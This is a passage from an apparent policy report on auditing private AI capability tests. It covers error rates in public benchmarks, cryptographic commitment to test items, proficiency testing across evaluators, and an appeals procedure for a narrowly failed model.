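Audits of public benchmarks suggest how many mistakes a private one might contain. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had people recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of the whole benchmark was faulty. The rate varied widely by subject, and in virology 57% of the checked questions had errors. Some had the wrong answer marked as correct, while others were unclear or had more than one right answer.

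Harder questions tend to be flawed more often, because fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the best models of the time. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, compared the test's chemistry and biology answers with published research. It estimated that the research directly contradicted about 29% of them, give or take 4 percentage points. This is close to the 30% of tasks that OpenAI considered broken in SWE-bench Pro.

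A wrong answer key does different damage depending on what the test is for. If a share *e* of the items have a wrong key, and a model with true accuracy *p* never happens to give the wrong answer the key wants, then

measured score = (1 − *e*)*p*.

With *e* at 6.5%, a model that is right 91% of the time scores 85%, and would fail if the pass mark were 86%. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same kind of mistake makes a model look safer than it is. If 30% of hacking tasks are impossible because of a faulty set-up, a model that can do every working task scores 70%, and a body with a danger threshold of 75% would let it through.

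A test can have a perfect answer key and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether each one supported its creators' claims about it. About half of the benchmarks set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, and 27% relied on items that were easy to get, such as questions from existing exams. For instance, a benchmark built from a no-calculator school exam will contain mostly easy numbers, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

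These benchmarks were all published, and experienced researchers built many of them. There is no reason to think a testing body's first private items will be much better. Outsiders found the faults in MMLU, SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam only because they could read the questions.

### Checks that leave the items hidden

A testing body can let outsiders check much of a test without showing them the items. It should publish the test's design, the number of attempts, time limits and tools it allows each model, and an estimate of the share of items that are faulty. It can make that estimate by asking specialists who had no part in writing the test to solve a random sample. If they find 4 faulty items in 100, the true rate is probably between 1% and 10%. Finding 12 in 300 would narrow the probable range to between 2% and 7%. The larger sample exposes three times as many items, but a body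 that may block a product from the market should accept that to get a more precise estimate.

Outsiders with security clearances can go further and read the items, the records of each run and the pass mark. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, already has staff who audit classified work. They could check whether every developer got the same number of attempts, who opened the files, and whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing a score. But an auditor who needs the agency's permission to publish "the test is unreliable" isn't much of a check on the agency. The auditor should at least be free to publish the conclusion, even if the evidence stays secret, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI allow.

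An auditor can also test for favouritism directly. It could submit the same model to the body twice, once as a large developer's and once as an unknown start-up's. If the results differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the body would need to explain why.

#### Proving that nobody changed the test

A hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can prove that nobody altered a test after seeing the results. Before the body receives the first model, it puts the items, scoring code and pass mark into one file, adds a long random string and publishes the file's hash. When it retires the items, it publishes the file so that anyone can hash it again and compare the two hashes. If staff had raised the pass mark from 84% to 86% to keep out a particular model, the hashes would not match. The random string stops people from checking guesses about the file's contents against the published hash.

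With a single hash, nobody can check anything until the body reveals the whole file. A Merkle tree, a standard method from cryptography, avoids this. It works as follows:

1. The body adds a different random string to each item and hashes each one separately.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results, and continues until a single hash is left.
3. It publishes that last hash.
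4. To prove that a particular item was in the test, it shows the item, its random string and the neighbouring hash at each level.

For 1,000 items there are 10 levels, so a reviewer needs one item and 10 hashes, and learns nothing about the other 999.

A hash proves only that the test hasn't changed, not that the test is good. The body could also cheat when it chooses items from a larger stock. For example, it could try a rival's model on all 5,000 items, then pick 500 that the model fails. To rule this out, it can commit to the whole stock in advance and let a public random number decide the draw. NIST's Randomness Beacon publishes a new number every minute. The body would announce that it will use the one from noon on the day after it receives the model. Once the body retires the items, the developer can repeat the draw and confirm that its model was tested on the right 500.

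#### Correcting old results

Outsiders can look for mistakes only after the body publishes its retired items. If items stay in use for a year, a developer may have to wait most of that year to learn that an error in the answer key kept its model off the market. When outsiders find faults, the body should recalculate its old verdicts and publish the ones that change. If a tenth of them change, its current verdicts probably have similar problems.

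A standards body needs more checking by outsiders with security clearances if it has to keep many retired test items secret because they would help someone make a weapon.

### A second laboratory

The most convincing check on a result is for someone else to reproduce it. Other industries have formal ways to arrange this. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, such as those that measure lead in drinking water or test electrical equipment. An accreditation body regularly sends assessors to examine a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, and to watch it work.

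To be accredited, a laboratory must act impartially, protect clients' confidential information, show that its methods suit their purpose and estimate the uncertainty of its results. It must also have a complaints procedure in which someone who didn't do the disputed work makes or approves the decision. Accreditation covers only the specific tests listed in it, so an AI evaluator accredited to measure refusals would need a separate assessment before claiming accreditation for hacking tests.

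NIST already runs a programme that accredits private laboratories, including some that test encryption products. Government staff review these laboratories' reports before approving a product, and an AI standards body might need a similar arrangement. However, AI testing lacks some of the foundations for this. A water laboratory can check its instrument with a solution that contains a known amount of lead, but nobody sells a reference model with a known level of hacking skill that a laboratory could use to check an AI test.

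Accredited laboratories also have to compare their results with those of others where they can. They usually do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser divides up one sample, such as a tank of water, and sends a portion to each laboratory without telling them the answer. It then scores each result as

*z* = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / *σ*,

where *σ* is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a *z* between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A laboratory at −3 or below, or at 3 or above, has to find out what went wrong.

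AI models suit this method in one respect, because every evaluator can test an identical copy of the weights, which is never quite possible with jars of water. Suppose eight evaluators give the same open-weight model the same 200 hacking tasks. The organiser takes the median result, 40%, as the accepted value and sets *σ* at 4 percentage points. An evaluator that got 43% has a *z* of 0.75. One that got 28% has a *z* of −3, and might discover that its software had been stopping the model after ten minutes.

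Suppose a ninth evaluator found a better set of tools and got 58%. Its *z* is 4.5, so the usual rules would rank it last, although it is the only one that found out what the model can do. For tests of dangerous abilities, the organiser therefore shouldn't use the average or median result as the accepted value. Instead, it can use a model in which it has planted a skill, as suggested earlier for checking evaluators' honesty, or take the highest result that others can reproduce as the standard.

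National institutes have started doing this. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B for its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to add unsupported claims when summarising a document. In 2025 a larger group tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The exercise on agents in which Kenya took part followed later that year.

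The American and British institutes also tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. They published their findings together, but each used mostly its own hacking tasks, so a difference between their scores could have come from the tasks rather than the testers.

These exercises are closer to joint research than to proficiency testing, because the institutes designed the tests together and mostly wanted to improve their methods. In a proficiency test, each institute would have to run the same tasks without knowing the others' results, and an organiser would publish all the scores. Secret items make this harder, because every extra institute that holds them could leak them. The institutes could use retired items for most rounds, since the purpose is to check the testers. To check a disputed verdict, the second laboratory needs live items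 and access to the same version of the model, preferably in an enclave.

### An appeal after a narrow failure

Suppose a testing body has a private test of 1,000 items and a pass mark of 86%. A developer's model gets 852 right, 8 too few. The developer learns only that the model failed, and appeals. The model stays off the market during the appeal, so the body should have to decide within, say, ten working days.

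The developer can first check how the test was run without seeing any questions. The body shows the developer the fingerprint of the weights, the settings and tools, the number of attempts, and a count of crashes, time-outs and empty replies. If the body tested the wrong version or 60 replies came back empty, the body should run the test again. In this case the record shows nothing wrong, so the dispute is about the questions.

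A panel of three specialists now reviews the items. None of them wrote the test or works for a developer, and all have any clearance it requires. Showing them only the 148 items the model got wrong could skew the result. If they found 12 of those faulty and removed them, the score would rise to 852 out of 988, or 86.2%, and the model would pass.

But the model may also have gained points on faulty items by giving the same wrong answer as the key, and nobody has checked for those. The panel should therefore review the 148 failures mixed with 148 randomly chosen successes, without being told which are which. Suppose it finds 4 faulty items among the successes. That rate suggests about 23 faulty items among all 852 successes. Removing those and the 12 faulty items among the failures leaves a score of 829 out of 965, or 85.9%, and the model narrowly fails.

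The panel can't be sure of the figure of 23, since it comes from only four faulty items. If the true number were 16 or fewer, the model would pass. The reviewers could read the other 704 successes, but at half an hour each that would take three people almost three weeks. It would be quicker to give the model 250 new items from the reserve and combine the results. The model would then need to succeed on 216 of the 250 to reach 86% overall.

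The body has to combine the two results instead of letting the model try again. A model with a true accuracy of 85% has about a 20% chance of passing a test of 1,000 items by luck. If it could take a second full test and keep the better score, the chance would rise to about 36%.

The appeal has exposed 296 items to three reviewers and 250 new ones to the model, and the developer's staff have read none of them. If the retest runs on the developer's servers, however, the 250 new items could end up in its logs. Those items are three months' supply for one field under the cheapest plan described earlier, which is a good reason to hold retests in an enclave.

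The developer also learns a little from the outcome of an appeal, because each model can now pass, fail, or fail and then win on appeal. For a developer that submits four models a year, this raises the number of possible models from 15 to 40 and the guaranteed margin of error from 5.7 points to 6.1. That small increase is worth accepting for a way to correct mistakes, provided the developer gets only the outcome at this stage. The panel should write down its reasons, and the body can publish them, along with the faulty items, when it retires the set.

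Most appeals should end with the panel, but a developer that still thinks the panel broke the rules should be able to go to a court or a government agency, which can review the procedure without reading the questions. The panel should be a standing one, because otherwise a dozen different people could read test items in a year with four appeals, for a total of almost 1,200 readings.
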